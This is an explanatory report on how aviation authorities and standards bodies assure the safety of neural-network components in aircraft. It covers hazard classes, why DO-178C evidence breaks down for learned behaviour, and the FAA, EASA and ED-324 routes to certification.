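# Assuring the Safety of Learned Behaviour in Aircraft: Methods and Unsolved Steps

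## What aviation safety assurance requires and where learned behaviour breaks it

Before an airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority must approve its design, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer has to show that the risks are acceptable, and the activities and evidence that justify that judgement are called *safety assurance*. For software and electronics, engineers write down what each part must do and then show that it does it.

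A *learned component* is a part of an aircraft system whose behaviour comes from training on data and which its makers freeze before use. The usual example is a neural network that processes camera images, a task for which hand-written rules tend to work poorly. Conventional assurance assumes that designers can explain every aspect of a design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states this assumption and acknowledges that such explanations do not readily extend to AI.

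### Sorting failures by the harm they could do

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a system that finds the runway with a camera and guides the aircraft towards it. This system is invented, but *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) names runway detection as a typical task for a neural network.

Safety assurance begins with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped working or worked wrongly. If the runway finder loses the runway and alerts the pilots, they fly the approach another way. If it places the runway thirty metres too far left in poor visibility and gives no warning, people may die. Engineers assign each such failure to a class that limits how often it may happen. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (official guidance on one accepted way to comply with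 a rule) for transport aeroplanes.

| Failure class | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, passengers in distress and possibly injured | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
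| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The FAA treats the limit as approximate and accepts a result that misses it by a factor of two or three. It does not require a calculation for minor failures. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that single failure is.

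The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from fairly rough arithmetic. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for system design as a whole. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same figure from the life of a fleet. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they accumulate about 10⁷ hours, so for none of a hundred such conditions to occur in that time, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby notes that modern fleets are far larger, so the number is best read as a convention that has worked. The FAA warns against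 relying on a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why software gets no failure rate

The last column of the table gives the *design assurance level* (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop an item, meaning a single piece of software or hardware. Development follows a V shape. On the left arm, engineers write requirements for the aircraft, use them to derive requirements for each system, and use those to derive requirements for each item. At the bottom, they design and build the item. On the right arm, they verify the item, then the system, then the whole aircraft against the requirements at the same level on the left. *Traceability* is the record of the links between requirements, design and tests. Engineers can use it to find the design that meets any requirement and the test that checks it, or to find the reason any piece of the design exists.

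Industry standards cover the stages of this work. ARP4761 describes the methods of safety assessment, including the hazard assessment above, and ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. At the bottom of the V, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware. The standards bodies SAE International and RTCA publish the ARP and DO documents, respectively. The FAA accepts these standards as one way to comply but does not require them.

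For hardware, analysts can use the probabilities in the table directly in calculations, because manufacturers know roughly how often parts such as pumps and circuits wear out or burn through, and these rates can be combined. Software does not wear out. With the same inputs and internal state, it does the same thing on its ten-thousandth flight as on its first, so when it misbehaves, the mistake has usually been there since someone wrote it. The FAA distinguishes an *error*, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or by crew or maintenance staff, from a *failure*, which is an event in which a part stops working as intended. An error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

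Engineers once caught such errors by testing a system exhaustively. A complex system has too many states for that, so they turned to *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more of it where the consequences are worse. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for Level A software, 33 of which someone independent of the developer must check. For Level C it counts 62, of which 8 need an independent check. No objective requires a measured failure rate. When a table lists 10⁻⁹ next to Level A, the figure applies to the failure condition on the aircraft, not to the software.

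Rushby points out that this is odd, because the hazard class sets a failure rate while the assurance level sets how many correctness checks are required, and it is not obvious why more checks should lower the rate. He favours an explanation from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, in which the checks support a claim of possible perfection, meaning that the software would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. More checking makes perfection more probable, and one can estimate the chance of failure from that probability. The argument is reasonable, but it does not appear in the standards.

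The industry relied mostly on its safety record. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software did what its specification called for, but the specification was wrong. This fits Rushby's view that most software errors begin as wrong requirements. It also means that conventional assurance is weakest where people turn their intentions into written requirements. This weakness matters for learned behaviour because developers convey some of their intentions through training data instead.

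### What engineers check inside a program

Under DO-178C, developers move from requirements to code in stages. They write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, then low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and then the source code. At each stage, a reviewer compares the result with the previous stage's. Testers write tests from the requirements, using both ordinary and abnormal inputs, and then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised.

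At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For the rule "if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttles are idle, raise the spoilers", testers have to show each condition changing the outcome on its own. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. A rule joining ten conditions with "and" would need eleven tests, whereas testing every combination would need 1,024.

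Rushby finds three purposes in this objective. It makes testing thorough. It forces the requirements to be detailed, since tests written from vague requirements would never reach every branch of the code. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might otherwise run in service and cause unintended behaviour.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a large formula built from small identical steps, which engineers call neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a further number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero:

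output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

If a neuron's weights are 1.5 and −2.0 and its bias is −0.3, inputs of 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.3, so it outputs 0.7. With the inputs swapped, the total is −1.75, so it outputs 0. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In the runway finder, the first layer would take the brightness of each pixel and the last would produce the coordinates of the runway's corners.

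A training program sets the network's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. In supervised learning, currently the kind most relevant to aviation, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as thousands of approach images with the runway corners marked. They start with random weights, run an example through the network and compute a *loss*, a number that grows with the distance between the output and the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly.

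The single neuron above can illustrate one such step. If the correct output for the inputs 0.8 and 0.1 is 1, the neuron's output of 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.09. The slope of that error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (0.7 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.48. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 1.5 to 1.548. After the same kind of update to the other weight and the bias, the output rises to about 0.80. Training repeats this over many examples, often millions of times. The developers then test the network on examples they held back and freeze the weights, so in flight the component only evaluates the formula.

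The number 1.548 came from the examples, the starting values and the step size, and there is no rationale for that particular value. An engineer could defend it in a design review only by pointing to the whole process that produced it.

### Following one requirement down

The chain of requirements for the runway finder starts with the requirement that the aircraft shall touch down on the runway. Engineers derive from this a requirement that the landing system shall not give a sideways position more than five metres wrong without a warning. They then use some geometry to derive a requirement for the item, which is that the detector shall mark the corners of the runway to within three pixels in stated conditions. (The figures are invented.) So far, the process is the same whether a person writes the detector or a training program produces it.

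In a hand-written detector, the next layer might include "mark an edge wherever brightness changes by more than 20 units between neighbouring pixels" and "discard edges shorter than 40 pixels". An engineer can explain why each rule is there and argue that, together with the others, these rules deliver the three-pixel accuracy. Each rule becomes a few lines of code with tests.

In the learned detector, the next layer down is a list of weights. A single weight, say −0.0372, cannot be traced to any requirement. It has a small effect on the output for nearly every image, and changing it might reduce accuracy slightly in fog, or not at all. The FAA says of this point in the process that "those links are broken": the designer can neither derive requirements that describe the learned algorithm nor show that those requirements cover the level above.

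Sources differ on what replaces low-level requirements when behaviour is learned. The FAA treats the trained algorithm itself as the low-level requirement. Luettig and colleagues give that role to the data, since developers can at least refine a high-level requirement into requirements on the data and on measured performance, and then into particular datasets and training settings. Both views leave a gap in traceability. On the FAA's view, everything below the weights traces properly, but nothing connects the weights to the requirements above them. On the other view, requirements can be traced down to the data but no further, because no argument leads from a dataset to what the network will do.

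How much the missing evidence matters depends on the DAL. Luettig and colleagues note that Level D software may need assurance only of its high-level requirements, while from Level C upwards the objectives apply to every layer. A learned component at Level D can therefore do without much of the missing evidence. This is a practical reason to begin, as the FAA proposes, with functions whose failure would do little harm.

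### The checks that stop working

Learned behaviour first breaks the derivation of low-level requirements. In conventional design, an engineer argues that if the lower-level requirements hold, the higher-level one must hold too. Training replaces this argument with a measurement, for example that the network got a set of examples right to within a certain number of pixels. Reviewers can and should still examine the choice of examples and the definition of the loss function, but they are then judging a training procedure and a sample of its results.

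Reviewers can still check the code that runs a neural network, but they learn little from it about how the network will behave. The program is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and a competent reviewer would pass it quickly. The same program could run a network that finds runways or one that finds lakes, because only the weights differ. Reviewers have no correct values to compare the weights with, since retraining from another random start can give different weights that perform about as well.

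Structural coverage also fails, and more misleadingly, because the score is high. Those loops contain hardly any decisions that depend on the image, so a single test image will execute nearly every line. A requirement to test both sides of each neuron's zeroing step, as if it were a branch, is also easy to meet, because a varied set of images will switch most neurons on and off at some point. But the network's answer depends on which neurons are on together. A thousand neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such combinations, and tests will only ever reach a tiny fraction of them.

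Full coverage therefore serves none of Rushby's three purposes in a neural network. It no longer implies thorough testing, and it gives developers no reason to write detailed requirements, because the network has no branching structure for them to match. There is also no idle block of code to find, because the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines of code, but Luettig and colleagues report that this "neuron coverage" proved ineffective and did not cover behaviour as line counts do in ordinary code. They consider it an open question how much testing is enough.

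Finally, learned behaviour breaks *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then work out the consequences. They can still do this for the chip that runs the network. But the network can get a runway's position wrong even when every part is working correctly, and the FAA accepts that it may not be possible to identify a learned component's anomalous behaviour in advance.

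This objection has a limit, though, because analysts already assess systems too intricate to list part by part. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Analysts can assess a learned component in the same way, by looking only at its external behaviour. Luettig and colleagues did this for a small network that uses electrical behaviour to recognise which device is plugged into an aircraft's electronics, with LEDs as the test case. They completed the ordinary hazard assessment without trouble. They classified mistaking another device for an LED as catastrophic, because of the risk of fire, and judging a broken LED to be healthy as major. Engineers can therefore still say what a wrong output would do, but they can no longer trace it to an internal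 cause or say when to expect it.

### How the standards bodies describe the gap

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021) reviews the existing software, hardware and system standards, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need. SAE's committee G-34 produced it with working group WG-114 of EUROCAE, the European body that publishes counterparts to the RTCA standards.

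In August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committees summarised their findings for the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Conventional standards assume that engineers work from knowledge written out as requirements and models, but machine learning works from data. The standards assume that people produce designs others can read and audit, but humans cannot directly understand the design of a trained model. They also assume that source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design of a trained model does not.

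The committees are leaving the aircraft and system standards unchanged and adding a new standard between those and the item standards. It covers the *machine learning constituent*, meaning one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers assure as a single unit. The first issue applies only up to Level C and only to frozen models trained by supervised learning. The committees were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

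The committees' position seems too simple. Their presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model recognise an object 98% of the time. A model that achieves this is correct, but it is still wrong in 2% of cases. Those wrong answers are not development errors in the usual sense, since the model meets its requirement, and they are not caused by a breakdown. Performance can also decline after approval because the surroundings have changed, even if the developers made no mistake. One remedy, which Luettig and colleagues consider possible in principle, would be to give the model a reliability figure and include it in the safety calculation with the pumps and circuits, but how to calculate such a figure is an open research question.

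The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In its roadmap, however, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned components. These positions are compatible because the regulations require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures do acceptably little harm, however it was developed, while the accepted methods of showing this fall short for learned components.

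### Frozen components and changing ones

The components discussed so far do not change after approval. The FAA calls these "learned AI" and distinguishes them from "learning AI", components that keep changing their behaviour in service. Because the two terms are easy to confuse, *continually learning component* is a better name for the second kind. The distinction depends on whether the designer still controls the algorithm once the aircraft is flying.

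A learned component does not change in service, so assurance can examine a fixed version. The developer can record data in service, train a better version and install it, but each version must go through assurance before it flies, which limits how often the component can be updated. A continually learning component changes too often for this approach. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of it, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself, including the chance that the component learns something false and gets worse. The FAA treats such components as a lower-priority research topic.

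Freezing the weights also makes it possible to divide the problem in two. In its plan, the FAA first treats the model as "just a mathematical function" and asks whether it is the right function. It then considers the hardware and software that compute the function, a part of the problem it calls "entirely traditional".

For the runway finder, the dividing line is a file that contains the network's equations and every weight. The old method works again for everything developed from that file. A reviewer can check that a line of code performs the weighted sum in the file, and a tester can compare the flight computer's outputs with those the equations give. If someone rounds the weights too coarsely while converting them for the aircraft's processor, that is an ordinary development error that ordinary checks can catch.

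"Entirely traditional" may be a little optimistic. Elsewhere in the roadmap the FAA acknowledges that conventional methods may need adapting, because they can trace the code only as far as the model's definition. Hardware is another difficulty. Luettig and colleagues ran their small network on existing avionics, but larger networks need specialised chips, which can produce slightly different results between runs because of how they work in parallel. DO-254 evidence would also depend on details of the chips' internal workings that some vendors are reluctant to disclose.

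These problems are familiar. A harder one is that even a perfectly implemented network may locate the runway incorrectly. The FAA foresees supplementary guidance for this problem and suggests the Overarching Properties, a general set of properties for approving any system, as one possible framework.

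## Agreeing with the authority on what must be shown

An applicant has to find out which evidence the authority will accept for a learned component before collecting it. Conventional avionics require little discussion, because both sides already know DO-178C and its companions. Those standards are a *means of compliance*, a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. No finished industry standard covers the learned part of the runway finder, so its maker has to negotiate a method with the authority.

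The FAA negotiates project by project and expects general guidance to come from the results, while EASA is writing a general framework first. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe has to work with both authorities.

### The FAA's route through single projects

Several of the seven principles behind the FAA's roadmap give an applicant a starting point. Existing rules and methods apply except where they prove inadequate. The FAA wants to proceed in small increments because it doubts that a single guideline could suit every use of AI. It wants early projects to be low-risk and will use industry standards as the committees finish them.

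The other principles limit the discussion. The FAA distinguishes learned components from continually learning ones. It considers only safety, so bias in training data counts only if it makes a system less safe, as when a monitor of pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The FAA also wants applicants to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a person, which affects who is responsible. In the FAA's view, a learned component may do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, because its designer is responsible for what it does. The maker of the runway finder therefore has to state which tasks it assigns to the system and which to the crew.

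An applicant can keep the risk low by choosing a function that does little harm when it fails, or an aircraft whose loss would hurt few people. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that Level D may be enough even for systems that could cause a loss of control. On that basis, a runway finder could start at Level D on a small drone, although the same network would need Level A to steer an airliner in fog.

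The FAA records its negotiations in *issue papers*. An issue paper sets out a question that existing guidance does not settle, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the answer they agree on. If a design has a feature that the regulations did not anticipate, the FAA can also write *special conditions*, which are extra rules for that design. The FAA publishes special conditions but normally shares an issue paper only with the applicant. Under the roadmap, issue papers tailor the criteria to one project, and special conditions record the resulting criteria so that later applicants can use them.

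The best-documented case is a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (Cofer works at Collins), describes the process. Collins replaced a processing-heavy computation with a compact neural network. It chose this function because the pilot always makes the decision, which put the function at Level D. It then sent the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and the conditions in which it must work, the training data and process, and the test results. On that basis, the two sides agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its Technical Standard Orders, which are minimum performance standards for equipment.

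Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the work with the FAA took more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins wanted to test the approval route itself, so the function gave aircraft no new capability.

The Collins case was about as easy as anyone could have picked, because the older algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins chooses to compute. The runway finder has no such source of answers. A person has to mark the corners in each image, and no one can list all the images a camera might produce. The FAA distinguishes between networks that stand in for a known calculation, networks that recognise features of an image, and networks that perceive the surroundings, and it plans to study an example of each. The Collins agreement concerns the first kind and settles little about the other two.

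In its meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed the characteristics on which it wants applicants to write requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, the error to expect on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in that error estimate. Applicants must also address how much a small change in the input changes the output, whether the data cover all valid inputs, and what the model does inside and outside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it must work. For each requirement, the FAA expects evidence about the system as installed on the aircraft.

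### Which promised documents have appeared

The FAA set out a timetable in 2024 for turning this experience into guidance.

| Planned item | Purpose | Planned date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project-specific issue papers | Gain experience on real applications | Continuing | At least one approved, for Collins |
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss it early | Draft by end of 2024 | Issue unconfirmed |
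| Policy memo | List considerations for starting an issue paper | Draft by end of 2024 | Issue unconfirmed |
| Certification position papers | Set stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 | Issue unconfirmed |
| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonised with other authorities | No date | Depend on stable policy |
| Industry standard for learned components | Offer a common method | No date | Draft in December 2026 |

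On 28 September 2026, half a year after the position papers were due, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no documents, so none of the planned papers was open for public comment. The FAA may have finished some of them or shared drafts with applicants, so an applicant should ask for the current versions before relying on the roadmap's dates.

The FAA also thought in 2024 that harmonised methods for highly critical learned components might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029, if government and industry did focused research together.

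Some members of Congress want the FAA to turn its case-by-case decisions into policy faster, and not only for AI. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would direct the agency to create stable policy, as far as practicable, on subjects that issue papers and special conditions commonly address. According to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, the bill has bipartisan support in both houses and would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill mainly concerns new kinds of aircraft such as electric air taxis, but a learned component on any aircraft would go through the same process.

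### EASA's levels of AI

EASA first asks how much a system leaves to people. EASA (2026) described its levels for this to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The runway examples in the table are invented.

| AI level | Relationship with people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts approach images in the background |
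| 1 | Assists a person in taking in information or deciding | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft with nobody on board |

EASA divides each of the top three levels in two. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that Level 1A covers simpler assistance and Level 1B covers help with decisions. A person can still override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

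The AI level reflects how much authority a system has, whereas the design assurance level (DAL) reflects how much harm its failure could cause. A runway mark on a display is only Level 1, but it could need DAL A because people may die if the crew follow a wrong mark in fog. EASA classifies a system by its authority, then also adjusts the assurance requirements according to its effect on safety, as it does with conventional systems. Some objectives depend on the AI level alone. In the ethics part of the guidance, for example, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* marks certain objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

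EASA will also initially accept only applications in which the learned part contains no item at DAL A or B and in which training was supervised and took place before installation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because the component is part of a larger system. The runway finder in its original form, guiding an airliner in poor visibility, exceeds what EASA will initially accept.

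The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the levels themselves. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Level 2 gives AI some operational authority, since a Level 2 system can act on its own under supervision. EASA answers that the human role must be workable, with training, alerts and a means of override, and concedes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

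### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. It is generic and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this material to the existing regulations for aircraft, air traffic management and other domains, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

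Neither proposal is in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that on 10 September EASA still had to respond to the comments. The second proposal had not yet been published at that time.

The assurance part of EASA's approach centres on *learning assurance*, the planned steps that give confidence that developers have found the errors in data and training and that the model will perform on new inputs. EASA had already worked this out in its concept papers, which are guidance for early applicants. From Issue 2 of the paper (2024), Bezzecchi and colleagues pick out the main objectives. Applicants must:

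- write requirements for the quality of the data and check the data against them;
- choose performance measures and test the model on data kept separate from training;
- give a calculated limit on how far performance may fall on new inputs, which EASA calls a generalisation bound;
- show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it;
- qualify the training tools, if they want to use the training process itself as evidence.

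Further objectives cover explaining the model's outputs and recording data in service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that EASA wants evidence of stable behaviour across the whole ODD, including rare combinations of conditions. It says statistical testing alone cannot provide this evidence because no finite test set covers such a large input space.

EASA's NPA would similarly require organisations to define the ODD, show that their training and test data represent it, set measurable performance indicators and keep monitoring the system in service. It would not allow learning in service.

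EASA asked for a generalisation bound while MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, was still investigating practical ways to produce one. An objective written this early may leave an applicant knowing exactly what EASA wants but with no accepted way of providing it.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, extending the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA was still offering the paper as "Proposed Issue 3". A manufacturer can work from Issue 2 if its network is frozen, was trained by supervised learning and operates with a pilot in charge.

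Until the rules are final, EASA also settles each case individually, using special conditions and *certification review items* (its counterpart to the FAA's issue papers). It takes the content of both from the concept paper.

### The industry standard and its W-shaped process

The joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard ED-324/ARP6983 could give both authorities a common method. It covers the machine learning constituent, which can contain several hardware and software items, for example one that prepares camera images and another that runs the network. The constituent can instead be part of a single item, such as a network inside a larger program.

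The committees have drawn up a W-shaped process for developing the constituent. The first V goes from requirements to a trained model and then checks that model. The second builds the model into aircraft equipment and checks the result. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) traces the documents and products through this process, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the activities. For the runway finder, the work would go roughly as follows.

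1. System engineers carry out the usual hazard assessment and decide what the constituent must do. If this puts the constituent at DAL A or B, they cannot use the standard.
2. They write the constituent's requirements, such as accuracy to within three pixels, and derive its ODD from that of the whole system. The system's ODD might specify approaches by day in light rain, and the constituent's would translate this into ranges of brightness, distance and camera angle.
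3. Data engineers turn the ODD into requirements on the data. They collect and label images and divide them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set.
4. Developers choose a network design and train it, often many times over.
5. Verifiers check the datasets and the trained model against their requirements. If the model fails, the developers go back to the data, the design or sometimes the requirements.
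6. The developers write a model description containing everything that someone would need to reproduce the model exactly, including its weights.
7. Software and hardware engineers implement that description under DO-178C and DO-254.
8. Verifiers check the constituent as a whole, and the system and aircraft after it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024), the implementation phase also includes an independent check of the data and the learning before the final check of the constituent's requirements.

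EASA's W places the learning steps in a lower V beneath the V for the system, but the order of work is much the same. The main addition to conventional practice is the peak in the middle, where developers must decide whether the model is good enough before implementing it. This check also helps them tell whether a fault comes from training the network or from copying it into the implementation.

Step 8 catches errors that checking each item separately would miss. For example, the item that prepares the images might crop them slightly differently from the program used in training. Both items could then meet their own specifications while the network marks every corner a few pixels off. Bezzecchi and colleagues say engineers can therefore judge whether the implemented model matches the trained one only after integration.

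The W does not supply the missing argument linking the data to the network's behaviour. The FAA has a related concern, that the standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. This is reasonable because the W has no safety record like the one that supports trust in conventional software. But product tests can mislead in ways that only an examination of the process can uncover. If near-copies of the test images slipped into the training set, the scores would look excellent, and someone would have to inspect how the team handled its data to find the problem.

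### The limits of the first issue, and its delay

The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It goes no higher than DAL C and includes only frozen models trained by supervised learning. It leaves out information security and human factors, for which the committees are preparing separate reports. Its objectives depend on a constituent's effect on safety, so a Level D constituent needs less evidence than a Level C one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committees, in which the authorities take part, could not agree on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

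Publication of the standard has been delayed repeatedly. In 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The June target for publication was also missed. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October, and EUROCAE lists a committee meeting on 7 December, with publication due by the end of that month.

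The standard's title has changed from development and assurance "guidelines" to "considerations". This need not make it weaker, since DO-178C is titled *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* and the industry treats it as binding in practice. The delay to the worked examples matters more. In 2025 the committees planned to publish use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives June 2027 for its report on them. Even if the standard meets its new date, its first users will probably have to interpret it without those examples.

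Even after publication, the FAA would have to recognise the standard in an advisory circular, and EASA in its own equivalent, before it became a means of compliance. EASA has attached conditions, including that the standard keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and reflect experience from a range of real projects. An applicant can use the draft to organise its work today, but has to get the authority to agree to the content separately.

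### Using the existing standards at low criticality

A maker whose neural network needs only Level D may be able to certify it under DO-178C as it stands. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes moving training out of the software process. System engineers train the network and hand the finished model to the software team, which uses the model's arithmetic as its low-level requirements.

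DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, provides a precedent for this. It includes an example in which system engineers produce a model and software engineers implement it, and industry commonly works this way. Dmitriev and colleagues apply DO-178C unmodified to the ordinary software around the network, and they exclude systems that keep learning in service.

The method makes the software evidence complete by leaving system engineers with the difficult task of showing whether the model finds what it should. DO-178C does not specify how to show this. At Level D this may be acceptable, because a wrong output from the model does little harm.

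The group tried its approach on a *runway sign classifier*, a neural network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. One version only informs the pilots about signs, for instance on an enhanced display. Another supports warnings or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without clearance. A third sends its output to an autonomous control system and could require DAL A or B, depending on the aircraft. The network's task is nearly the same in all three, but the required assurance level rises as the aircraft does more with the output. A manufacturer can therefore get the classifier into service sooner by offering the advisory version first.

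An early version of the classifier met the objectives for Level D using existing standards alone. To reach Level C in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), the group had to add architectural protection (two dissimilar networks) and assurance techniques specific to machine learning. Both versions are research demonstrations, and an authority might demand more of an actual product. It would scrutinise the redundancy in particular, because two networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

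### Case by case or framework first

The case for working project by project is that nobody yet knows which evidence will matter. The Collins project gave the FAA an actual network and test results to discuss. Evans reports that Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years before moving to Northrop Grumman, told a panel that the FAA wants industry to help teach it.

The disadvantage is that the lessons tend to stay with those who took part. A second company with a similar function may have to repeat much of the negotiation, and it cannot estimate the cost beforehand. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses so that companies can see what is expected. A published framework sets out expectations from the start and applies equally to competitors, but the people writing it have to guess what will work, as with the generalisation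 bound. EASA also has less choice than the FAA about whether to write such rules, because the EU's AI Act calls for them.

Industry mostly favours the FAA's approach. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, American manufacturers ask regulators to start with low-risk uses, to write new rules only where existing ones have real gaps, and to avoid acting alone. They warn that moving too quickly could leave regions with irreconcilable rules, which seems to be a comment on EASA. They also don't want aviation safety rules to cover bias and discrimination, whereas EASA's framework has a section on ethics.

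The association asks that a learned system meet the same safety requirement as a conventional system with the same risk, which is reasonable because passengers have no reason to care which technique failed. It also asks regulators to judge the model by its role in the system and not to regulate the model itself. That works where a wrong output does little harm or where other equipment would catch it. But when a failure may happen at most once in 10⁹ flight hours, observing the system from outside cannot provide the evidence needed, and conventional software meets that standard only with detailed checks of its internal workings. Showing that a learned system is equally safe may therefore require different evidence, and probably more of it. The association expects current certification to be largely suitable for learned components, which goes further than the FAA, which is confident only about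 the regulations.

In practice the two authorities are closer than their strategies suggest. Both start with frozen models at low criticality, negotiate individual cases, and take part in the committees behind ED-324. After a joint conference in 2026, they agreed to work on harmonising approval pathways for advanced technologies (AVweb, 2026). Until those pathways are harmonised, a company selling in both markets risks paying for two sets of evidence. The prudent course from the start of a project is to record the development process in the detail EASA wants and to measure the finished product the way the FAA wants.

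### What the authorities have approved so far

It is unclear whether any authority has yet certified a neural network for use in flight. The Collins issue paper is an agreement on how to show compliance and does not approve equipment for installation. In Europe, EASA was handling several applications in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

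One candidate for a first approval was a camera system that detects other aircraft, which EASA expected to certify in early 2026. Waller lists visual traffic detection among the concrete uses of machine learning in aviation. In September 2026, however, EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that aviation was "already" exploring AI to assist aircrew, and its list of recent results contained guidance, proposed rules and research but no certified product. EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval there, so the omission suggests, though only indirectly, that the approval had not happened by then.

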